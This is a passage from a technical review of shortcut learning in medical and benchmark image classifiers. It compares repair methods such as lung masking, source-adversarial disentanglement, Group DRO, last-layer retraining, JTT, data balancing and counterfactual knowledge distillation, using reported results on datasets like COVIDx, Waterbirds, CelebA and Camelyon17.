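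The organ outlines probably reveal the source dataset because patients and their positioning differ between datasets, although errors by the program that drew the outlines could also differ. Dack and Dai's experiment shows that cropping a radiograph is not enough to hide its source. They did not train a disease classifier, so the experiment does not measure accuracy for pneumonia inside or outside the training hospitals.

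### Masking text and filling the gap

Text detection is more selective than cropping. A program finds the printed characters and covers them, and inpainting can then fill the gap. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026), which describes such a system for removing patients' names and other identifying text, warns that blank regions and mask edges can also become shortcuts. If one hospital prints text on its images and another does not, a classifier can identify the first hospital from the black boxes covering the text just as well as from the text itself.

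Inpainting reduces this risk by keeping the images close to ordinary radiographs, but the filled-in regions can themselves become a cue, as with the skin patches. Placing identical masks on every image, as Dack and Dai did with their corner patches, avoids that problem but also covers some useful pixels.

*From Redaction to Restoration* argues for inpainting on the grounds that repaired images resemble real ones. That resemblance doesn't show whether removing text helps at another hospital. To test this, one would have to compare networks trained with and without the text on images from the training hospital and from other hospitals. Swapping in a new marker is a quicker but partial check. If the swap no longer changes the prediction, the network has stopped using markers, though it may still recognise the hospital in other ways.

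### Keeping only the lungs

Segmenting the lungs and erasing the rest of the image removes the text, the token and the shoulders. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, trained networks on either whole or segmented versions of 2,678 radiographs from eight sources. On test images from the same sources, segmentation lowered the best F1 score for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83. The F1 score for identifying an image's source fell from 0.93 to 0.78, but remained 0.91 for one large source, the RSNA pneumonia collection.

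Teixeira and colleagues interpret the lower disease score as more realistic. They cite attribution maps, which mostly highlight the upper corners, where text usually appears, for networks trained on whole images, and the lungs for networks trained on the lungs alone. But the second group had no image content outside the lungs to use, so its maps could hardly have highlighted anything else.

They also trained on COVID-19 images from one collection and tested on COVID-19 images from others, reaching an average F1 score of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.9 with segmented images. This is better than guessing, but they did not run the same test on whole images, so the result does not measure the benefit of segmentation. RSNA images without COVID-19 also appeared in both training and testing, so a network that had learned to associate RSNA images with the absence of COVID-19 could have kept part of its advantage.

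Trivedi and colleagues compared whole and masked images using test data from an outside source. They trained on 15,312 patients in COVIDx, which combines five collections, and tested on more than 31,000 radiographs from a consortium of Chinese hospitals. The task was to distinguish normal lungs, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They combined masking with histogram equalisation, which evens out differences in contrast. With features from a network already trained on chest radiographs, the two steps lowered the AUC on COVIDx from 0.97 to 0.92 but raised it on the Chinese images from 0.55 to 0.65. The experiment does not show how much of that gain came from masking.

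A mask can also remove medical information. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) reports that tight masks consistently lowered performance on NIH images and that looser masks lowered it less. Results from NIH alone do not show whether the tight masks removed useful information or only shortcuts. The study also split the data by image rather than by patient, so some patients may have been in both the training and test sets.

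*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes networks that still used each image's source as a shortcut after the researchers had segmented and cropped the lungs. One possible reason is that some images came from a scanner used only in a COVID-19 ward. Such a scanner would leave the same signature on all its images, including inside the lungs, where segmentation can't remove it.

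### Training against a source predictor

Instead of deciding which pixels reveal the source, one can penalise the network for keeping any information about it. Trivedi and colleagues call this feature disentanglement. A fixed, pretrained network turns each radiograph into a list of features, and a small trainable part compresses these into 64 numbers. One classifier predicts the disease from the 64 numbers and another predicts the source. The total loss is

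$$E=\sum_i L_{\text{disease}}(x_i)-\lambda\sum_i L_{\text{source}}(x_i).$$

The source classifier learns to lower its loss, while the part that compresses the features learns to lower $E$, which raises the source classifier's loss. A step between them does this by reversing the sign of the gradient. The researchers lowered $\lambda$ from 10 towards 1 during training, so that training focused first on removing source information and later on the disease. After each pass through the data, they trained the source classifier until it stopped improving, which made the results more stable.

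The table shows the AUC for detecting the disease on COVIDx, for detecting it on the outside images, and for identifying which COVIDx collection an image came from. A repair should raise the disease AUC on the outside images and bring the collection AUC close to 0.5.

| Pretrained features | Repair | Disease, COVIDx | Disease, outside | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | None | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
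| | Masking and equalisation | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| | Disentanglement | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| | Both | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| | Masking and equalisation | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| | Disentanglement | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| | Both | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| COVID-Net | None | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| | Masking and equalisation | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| | Disentanglement | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
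| | Both | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

At the outside source, disentanglement on whole images gave an AUC 3 to 6 points higher than masking and equalisation for all three sets of features. Combining the approaches helped with one set and made no difference with another. With the third, adding disentanglement to masked images lowered the AUC from 0.63 to 0.62, a difference within the noise. Trivedi and colleagues nevertheless write that disentanglement improved generalisation in all cases.

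The repaired networks still performed poorly at the outside source, where the best average accuracy per class was 49%, compared with 33% for guessing. A source AUC near 0.5 may also overstate how completely the source information was removed, because the source classifier that the network trained against was linear. It could not have detected source information that depended on nonlinear combinations of the 64 numbers.

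The composition of COVIDx also limits the method. All 421 COVID-19 patients came from four small collections, while all the normal images and all but 28 of the 6,040 images of other pneumonia came from the RSNA collection. Any feature that separates COVID-19 from the rest therefore also separates the collections, and the penalty pushes the network to discard it. Without those 28 images, source and diagnosis would coincide perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues point out that such methods cannot work in that case, because a network with no information about the source would have none about the diagnosis.

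### Chest drains and other traces of treatment

A chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), shows that a patient has been treated, whereas the shortcuts described so far come from how a hospital takes and stores its images. Zech and colleagues note that drains often appear in NIH images with pneumothorax, so a network might learn to detect the drain. In an emergency department, it could then miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they haven't been treated yet and have no drain.

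Cropping does not remove a chest drain, because the drain lies across the chest. Lung masks also keep much of it, and painting it out means inventing the lung tissue behind it. Training against a hospital predictor addresses the wrong variable, since doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. For the same reason, a model that relies on drains may still score well on images from other hospitals. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical use.

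Rafferty and Rajan give other examples, such as breathing tubes in intensive care patients and pacemakers as a sign of chronic heart disease. A pacemaker is harder to classify as an artifact than a hospital token is, because it carries information about the patient's heart. Whether the network should use it depends on what the doctor wants to know.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tests for the drain shortcut by labelling drains and comparing performance on positive images with and without them. The negative images in both cases have no drain. The test is run on NIH images and on CheXpert, the Stanford dataset that supplied the training images. The drain labels can also define groups for retraining.

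### What now counts as good practice

Shortcuts are easiest to guard against before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for particular cues, which reveal a shortcut if they can separate positive from negative images. These detectors found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of these, BIMCV, supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. Taking negative images from another source can therefore create a shortcut that a collection does not have by itself. For larger collections, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers a free tool that summarises the images and selects some for manual review.

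To check whether cropping, masking or normalisation has removed information about an image's source, researchers can train a network to identify the source from the processed images. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) does this for breast X-rays by keeping the network and preprocessing unchanged and replacing the diagnosis labels with the dataset of origin. If the network scores highly, engineers cannot rely on the preprocessing and have to check the disease rates at each source. A disease classifier may still not use the source information. The classifier trained on Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort performed equally well on internal and external test data, even though the images kept all their hospital marks, because the marks no longer predicted pneumonia.

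The main test remains accuracy at hospitals that contributed nothing to training. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network on each of four large datasets and tested them on all four. Performance fell substantially on datasets the networks had not been trained on. They chose the decision threshold on validation images from the training source and kept it for the outside tests, as a hospital without labelled images of its own would have to do. Zech and colleagues instead set the threshold on each test set to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases. Their jointly trained network correctly cleared 70.6% of the pneumonia-free images in the pooled set, but only 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% at Indiana. Separate results for each hospital are therefore more useful than a pooled figure.

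Rafferty and Rajan also recommend routinely auditing for artifacts, recording scanners and processing, and reporting results separately by age and sex. When several hospitals share a cue, external testing must be combined with direct tests, such as swapping markers or using positive images without drains. *Mask of truth* (Sourget et al., 2024) instead starts with the clinically relevant regions, so it doesn't require listing every possible shortcut first. If a network still detects a lung disease with the lungs blacked out, it must be using some other cue, even if no one has identified it.

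## Retraining on groups defined by the artifact

Balancing worked for Zech and colleagues' hospital marks, and it extends to any labelled artifact. An engineer sorts the training images into groups by class and artifact status, then retrains so that the rare groups, in which the artifact points to the wrong class, count for more. This requires group labels and enough images in the rare groups to learn from, but no mask, artifact direction or decision about which pixels to change.

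### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted Group DRO to large neural networks. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ for a network with weights $\theta$, the method looks for

$$\min_\theta\max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the group weights $q_g$ are at least zero and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest weighted average puts all the weight on the worst group. Jumping to the currently worst group at every step can make training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues shift the weights gradually:

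$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the group weights change. Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0. With $\eta=0.5$, the update multiplies the weights by 1.05, 1.11, 1.05 and 2.72, then divides them by their sum to give about 0.18, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.46. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the reweighted loss. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the last weight to 0.68. In ordinary training, a group of ten images among 1,000 has a weight of 0.01 throughout. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the training time.

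### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets that have since become standard benchmarks. They made the first, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, so the background serves as the artifact. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Some later papers swap the landbird and waterbird counts.) The second dataset is CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can treat a man's face as evidence against blond hair.

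A large network can fit every training image. Its loss is then close to zero in all groups, so changing the group weights has little effect. But the network may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land individually, as happened in Delzer and Bender's brightness dataset. Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training images. Sagawa and colleagues regularised their networks either by stopping training early or by penalising large network weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

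| Regularisation | Training | Waterbirds, training images | Waterbirds, test | CelebA, training images | CelebA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 100.0 | 60.0 | 99.9 | 41.1 |
| | Group DRO | 100.0 | 76.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Strong weight penalty | Ordinary | 35.7 | 21.3 | 40.4 | 37.8 |
| | Group DRO | 97.5 | 84.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 7.1 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 25.0 |
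| | Group DRO | 74.2 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

Regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy. When a network can't fit all the training data, ordinary training loses accuracy on the rare group, because that group barely affects the average loss. Group DRO loses some accuracy on the common groups instead. Sagawa and colleagues write that Group DRO brought no improvement under standard regularisation. This is true of CelebA, but on Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher than that of ordinary training.

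Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. With the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add a term to each group's loss,

$$L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps working on the small group until its loss is about 0.23 lower than that of the large one. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. At $C=4$ the term overcorrected, and the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

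After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group and 88.9% in the worst CelebA group, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for ordinary training. Accuracy on test images with the same group proportions as the training data fell by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 points on CelebA.

### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO retrains the whole network and needs a group label for every training image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most of this work is unnecessary, because ordinary training already teaches the network the core feature and the problem is how the last layer weights it.

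They tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of birds on their usual background, then replacing the test images' backgrounds with plain grey.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, original test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

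The network in the bottom row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it misclassified most such birds in its worst group. On images with no background, however, it classified birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

The repair, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps every layer but the last. Let $z_i$ be the features that these layers compute for image $i$, and let the label $y_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$. DFR fits a new last layer $w$ by logistic regression on a balanced set $\hat D$, which has equally many images from each group:

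$$\min_w\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{i\in\hat D}\log\big(1+e^{-y_iw^\top z_i}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, so the new layer can drop features. This matters because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. Kirichenko and colleagues drew ten random balanced subsets from the validation images and averaged the resulting layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results were about as high as with Group DRO, and the method used no group labels for the training images.

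Refitting should use images that the network has not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images worked significantly worse, presumably because the network has memorised the rare ones, which makes their features look better than they are. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) divides the training data, using one part to learn the features and another to fit the final classifier.

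Whether a network has learned the core feature depends on its training data. The Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so some of their bird features may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. A refitted last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not when it always agreed. With easier core features, such as another digit or a piece of clothing, refitting still worked at 100% agreement.

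Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network's last layers sometimes discard important attributes that earlier layers have learned. They fit the new classifier on selected features from all layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Using the first network's mistakes as labels

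Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, needs no group labels for the training images either, and no balanced set. It trains a network for a limited number of epochs and collects the set $E$ of training images that this network gets wrong. It then trains a new network in which those images count $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

$$L=\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

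This relies on the network learning the shortcut early, so that most of the images it misclassifies are ones where the shortcut fails. If it trains for too long, it fits those images as well, and $E$ becomes uninformative. On Waterbirds, the method worked when the first stage lasted between 40 and 60 epochs.

The mistakes are a crude substitute for group labels. On Waterbirds, $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (roughly 49 of 56), but these made up only 19.1% of its approximately 260 images. That is still far above their 1.2% share of the training data. Waterbirds on water also appeared in $E$ more often than expected by chance, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class. A cleaner set might not have been better, since removing these images lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

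JTT's worst-group accuracy, 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, lies between that of ordinary training (72.6% and 47.2% in the same study) and Group DRO. But Liu and colleagues chose the number of epochs and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they chose them by average accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% and 40.6%. JTT therefore needs fewer group labels but still depends on them. On Waterbirds, about 120 labelled validation images were enough, but half as many gave only 76.0%.

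### Balancing as a rival to all three

A much simpler approach is to balance the groups and train as usual. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared two ways of balancing against Group DRO and JTT. Subsampling discards images at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws equally often from each group. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation images. The table lists their results alongside those from the studies by Sagawa, Liu and Kirichenko and their colleagues.

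| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds, earlier studies | Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA, earlier studies | CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.7–74.9 | 85.5 | 46.9–47.8 | 79.7 |
| JTT | None | 86.7 | 85.6 | 81.1 | 75.6 |
| Reweighting groups | All images | 88.0 | 87.6 | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| Subsampling groups | All images | – | 89.1 | – | 85.6 |
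| Group DRO | All images | 91.4 | 87.1 | 88.9 | 86.9 |
| DFR | Balanced set only | 92.9 | – | 88.3 | – |

Subsampling matched Group DRO within the margin of error and took about a seventh of the time per epoch, although it leaves only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. It also depends less on regularisation. In a linear classifier, this is because unpenalised logistic regression ends up with the widest-margin boundary when the classes can be separated perfectly. That boundary depends only on the images nearest to it, so deleting images can move it but reweighting them can't. Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. With weak regularisation, subsampling lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy on average over four datasets, while Group DRO lost 10.3 and reweighting 12.

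The results for ordinary training cast more doubt on the earlier claims. Group DRO beat it on Waterbirds by 28 points in Sagawa and colleagues' study but by less than 2 in Idrissi and colleagues', and on CelebA the lead fell from 41 points to 7. The gap probably shrank because the wider search for settings left ordinary training with much less to gain. That search depended on group labels, and when Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. They advise using group labels for the validation set first. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has such labels should also train on them, as DFR does.

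Balancing did clearly worse than Group DRO on one text dataset, MultiNLI, where words such as "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other. Group DRO reached 78.0%, and the best balancing method reached 69.6%. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain such a word, so a classifier already has to learn other features, and balancing discards data to remove a fairly mild shortcut. A watermark that appears in a small share of the images could pose the same problem.

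### Skin lesions grouped by seven artifacts

In Waterbirds, one artifact defines four groups of known size. Real images often have several artifacts at once. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, grouped 12,360 ISIC 2019 training images by the seven artifacts from the earlier study by Bissoto, Valle and Avila. With $k$ yes-or-no artifacts and $K$ classes there are

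$$K\cdot 2^k$$

groups, so each new artifact doubles the number. Seven artifacts and two classes (melanoma and benign) give 256 groups. Only a little over 90 of them contained any images, and some of those may have held very few.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each artifact on a smaller annotated collection, then used these classifiers to produce the artifact labels. Classifier errors matter more when there are many groups, because an image with a wrongly detected gel bubble can end up almost alone in its group. Group DRO will then raise that image's weight as long as the network misclassifies it.

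Bissoto and colleagues again tested on trap sets, which reverse the artifacts' correlations at test time. In the hardest version, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.58, little better than guessing, and Group DRO reached 0.68. The researchers then edited the test images, replacing everything outside the lesion with random noise and enlarging the lesion to fill the picture. This raised Group DRO to 0.74, but it also raised the ordinary network to more than 0.72 without retraining. Most of the total gain was therefore available without defining groups, although the editing requires outlines of the lesions.

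That result also supports Kirichenko and colleagues' claim, since the ordinary network must have learned useful features of the lesion despite the strong shortcuts. We can't learn much from it about coloured patches, because the trap sets reversed the correlation for rulers, hair and dark corners, but patches appeared with benign lesions in both the training and the test images.

Group DRO could not have repaired the patch shortcut using Nauta and colleagues' ISIC images, because no malignant lesion had a patch. The group "malignant, with patch" would be empty, so Group DRO would have no loss to minimise for it, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no images. Both methods would need images in this group, which could be made, for example, by pasting patches beside malignant lesions.

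Results were mixed on images from four other sources. Group DRO alone helped on PH2, a set of 200 lesion images with dark corners like those in ISIC, but not on one set whose rulers look different. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that their networks had learned to ignore the known artifacts rather than to rely on medically meaningful features.

### Pneumothorax grouped by chest drain

Radiographs can be divided into four groups by whether the patient has pneumothorax and whether a chest drain is present. The group that matters most is untreated pneumothorax, without a drain. According to *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020), more than 70% of the pneumothorax cases in one dataset had a drain, and a classifier's sensitivity dropped by 13.2% on data without drains. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* also found that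 CheXNet, a radiograph classifier, detected pneumothorax poorly when none of the patients had a drain and better as the share with drains rose.

Large public datasets do not come with drain labels, so researchers have had to make them. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, two data science students without medical training independently labelled CheXpert images until they had found 300 cases of pneumothorax with a drain. They discarded images on which they could not agree. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used a more automated method. Radiologists listed terms for drains, a program searched for those terms in the written reports of another dataset, and a network trained on the resulting labels then classified the NIH images.

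Hand labels may also cover only some of the groups. NEATX is a set of manual drain labels for 3,709 NIH images, all with pneumothorax. For images without pneumothorax, *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses labels from a network trained on NEATX. Its training examples of drains all came from patients with pneumothorax, so the network's errors may differ between the two classes.

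Even when a detector is very accurate, most of the images it assigns to a rare group can be wrong. The one in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its NEATX test set and had an accuracy of 97.1%, so all its errors were false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients without pneumothorax have a drain, and the detector raises a false alarm for 3% of the rest. It would put 397 images in the group "no pneumothorax, with drain", and 297 of them would have no drain. If training gave this group a quarter of the weight, most of that weight would go to images without a drain. The study warns of noise in these labels. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO can keep a high worst-group accuracy when the groups are imperfect, but it may not when three quarters of a group is wrong.

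Discarding doubtful cases reduces such errors but leaves less data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used a drain classifier with an AUC of 0.84, measured on only 60 images. It kept a CheXpert image only if its score was below the 10th percentile or above the 90th percentile of the validation scores, which would remove about 80% of images if their scores were distributed like the validation scores. The remaining images have the most obvious drains or the clearest absence of one, so accuracy on them may be higher than it would be in a hospital.

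The groups are even smaller when the disease is rare. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, a validation set of 17,194 images from a Spanish hospital included 53 with pneumothorax, and only 6 of those came from one of the two makes of scanner, too few to measure accuracy reliably for that group. Delzer and Bender argue that this difficulty doesn't show up in benchmark studies because their validation sets usually contain plenty of rare-group images to tune on.

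### Finding the artifact from the network's errors

Some recent work tries to avoid using group labels entirely. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) start from a trained network and a held-out set that has only class labels. For each class, they split the network's activations into about ten concepts, each a pattern that can be present or absent but never negative. They then shift a misclassified image's activations by one gradient step towards the correct answer.

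The concepts that change when a gradient step corrects a misclassified image can reveal a shortcut. If the network misses a waterbird standing on land, the bird features are already present, so the step mostly adds sea. For a landbird mistaken for a waterbird, the step removes sea. A concept that often appears when the step corrects a miss and often disappears when it corrects a false alarm is probably a shortcut. Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA.

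On Waterbirds, the suspicious concepts were mostly background. On CelebA, they corresponded only weakly to gender, with an average correlation of 0.16 and none above 0.4. The method may have found other shortcuts there, or it may have divided gender among several concepts. A person has to look at the image patches that activate a concept and decide whether it is an artifact. The method also needs errors caused by the shortcut. If every horse in the held-out set has a source tag and no other picture does, relying on the tag causes no errors, so the method can't detect it.

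## Five repair methods compared on scarce data

A hospital may have fewer than ten training images in its rarest group, far fewer than the Waterbirds or CelebA benchmarks have, and even fewer to spare for validation. Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods under these conditions: last-layer retraining, Group DRO, projective ClArC, Right Reason ClArC and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which generates new images for the rare groups.

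### Datasets and starting networks

Four of the five datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and each came in two versions. In the symmetric version, a shortcut feature agreed with the label in 98% of each class, which left eight training images and two validation images in each of the two rare groups. In the asymmetric version, half of class A had the shortcut feature but only 2% of class B did, which left one rare group of the same size.

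- Squares: synthetic pictures of a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness decides the class, and the background's brightness is the shortcut.
- Smiling faces: CelebA photographs with a watermark in every picture. The watermark's opacity is the shortcut.
- Blond hair: CelebA photographs in which gender is the shortcut.
- Camelyon17: microscope images from two hospitals, showing either healthy tissue or breast cancer metastases. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's more purple, and this colour cast is the shortcut.
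- Follicles: 1,507 images of follicles from rat ovaries. The number of cell layers around the egg cell decides the class, and the follicle's size is the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used this dataset as it was, with 117 images in the smallest group.

A network can use gender and follicle size as shortcuts even though they are not artifacts. For each version, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and applied every repair to that network. Most of the test sets were much larger than the training sets; Camelyon17, for example, had 1,700 test images per group.

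### Generating images for the rare groups

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) starts from a network that already relies on a shortcut. For each image, a generator looks for a small, realistic change that flips the network's prediction. The changed image is called a counterfactual. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then judges whether it belongs to the newly predicted class. If it doesn't, it joins the training set with its original label, and the network trains further on the enlarged set.

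Suppose a network treats a bold watermark as a sign of a smile. Given a smiling face with a bold watermark, the generator can change the prediction to "not smiling" by fading the watermark. The person is still smiling, so the teacher rejects the new class, and the training set gains a smiling face with a faint watermark, which was a rare combination. If the generator also closes the mouth, the result is an unsmiling face with a faint watermark. The training set already has many of these, so Delzer and Bender discard them, while the original method kept them and gave them the new label.

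Following the classifier's gradients at the pixels would often produce faint noise that flips the prediction without visibly changing the image. Delzer and Bender therefore used a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures, and trained it on the same biased images as the classifier. In their search, they follow the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier and try to change one feature at a time. When they make several counterfactuals from one image, they block the changes already used so that later counterfactuals reveal other features.

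The method needs no group labels, even for deciding when to stop training. It uses the feedback accuracy,

$$\frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{all}}},$$

where $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of counterfactuals made from validation images and $N_{\text{true}}$ is the number whose new class the teacher accepts. A high value means that the network usually changes its prediction only when the class really changes.

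Distillation can work even when the training set has no images from the rare groups. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO need images from every group, and the two ClArC methods need at least one class that has images both with and without the artifact. With Nauta and colleagues' skin lesions, a generator could add a coloured patch beside a malignant lesion to change the network's prediction to "benign". The teacher would still label the lesion malignant, and the training set would gain its first malignant lesion with a patch. This is only a possible application, but Bender and colleagues improved classifiers of blond hair when an added artifact matched the label in every training image.

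The drawback of distillation is that it needed the most compute of the five methods, because Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image. Projective ClArC typically needed only one or two minutes of fine-tuning. Two later papers, *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), combine distillation with a faster generator.

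### Results with correct group labels

In the first comparison, Delzer and Bender gave the other four repair methods the correct group labels. Each cell shows average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | No repair | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
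| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
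| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

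Distillation had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine rows. Its mean over all nine was 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for Right Reason ClArC. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was smaller, 63.4% to 60.5%. On the symmetric smiling faces, distillation was clearly the best repair, but the network still misclassified almost half of its worst group. On the same faces, Group DRO raised average group accuracy by five points but reduced worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

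The ranking reversed on asymmetric Camelyon17. Last-layer retraining had the highest average accuracy, 0.3 points ahead of projective ClArC, and Group DRO had by far the highest worst-group accuracy. Distillation left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by about six points. Delzer and Bender suspected that poor counterfactuals were the cause but could not confirm it, because the images looked plausible and judging whether altered tissue shows cancer takes a pathologist's expertise. They tried several other settings without success.

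The choice of generator can matter a lot. In an earlier experiment on symmetric Camelyon17, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, replaced their search procedure with three older ones. Their own procedure raised average group accuracy from 55.3% before any repair to 78.7%. One of the older procedures left it at 55.3%, and the other two lowered it to 48.4% and 50.8%.

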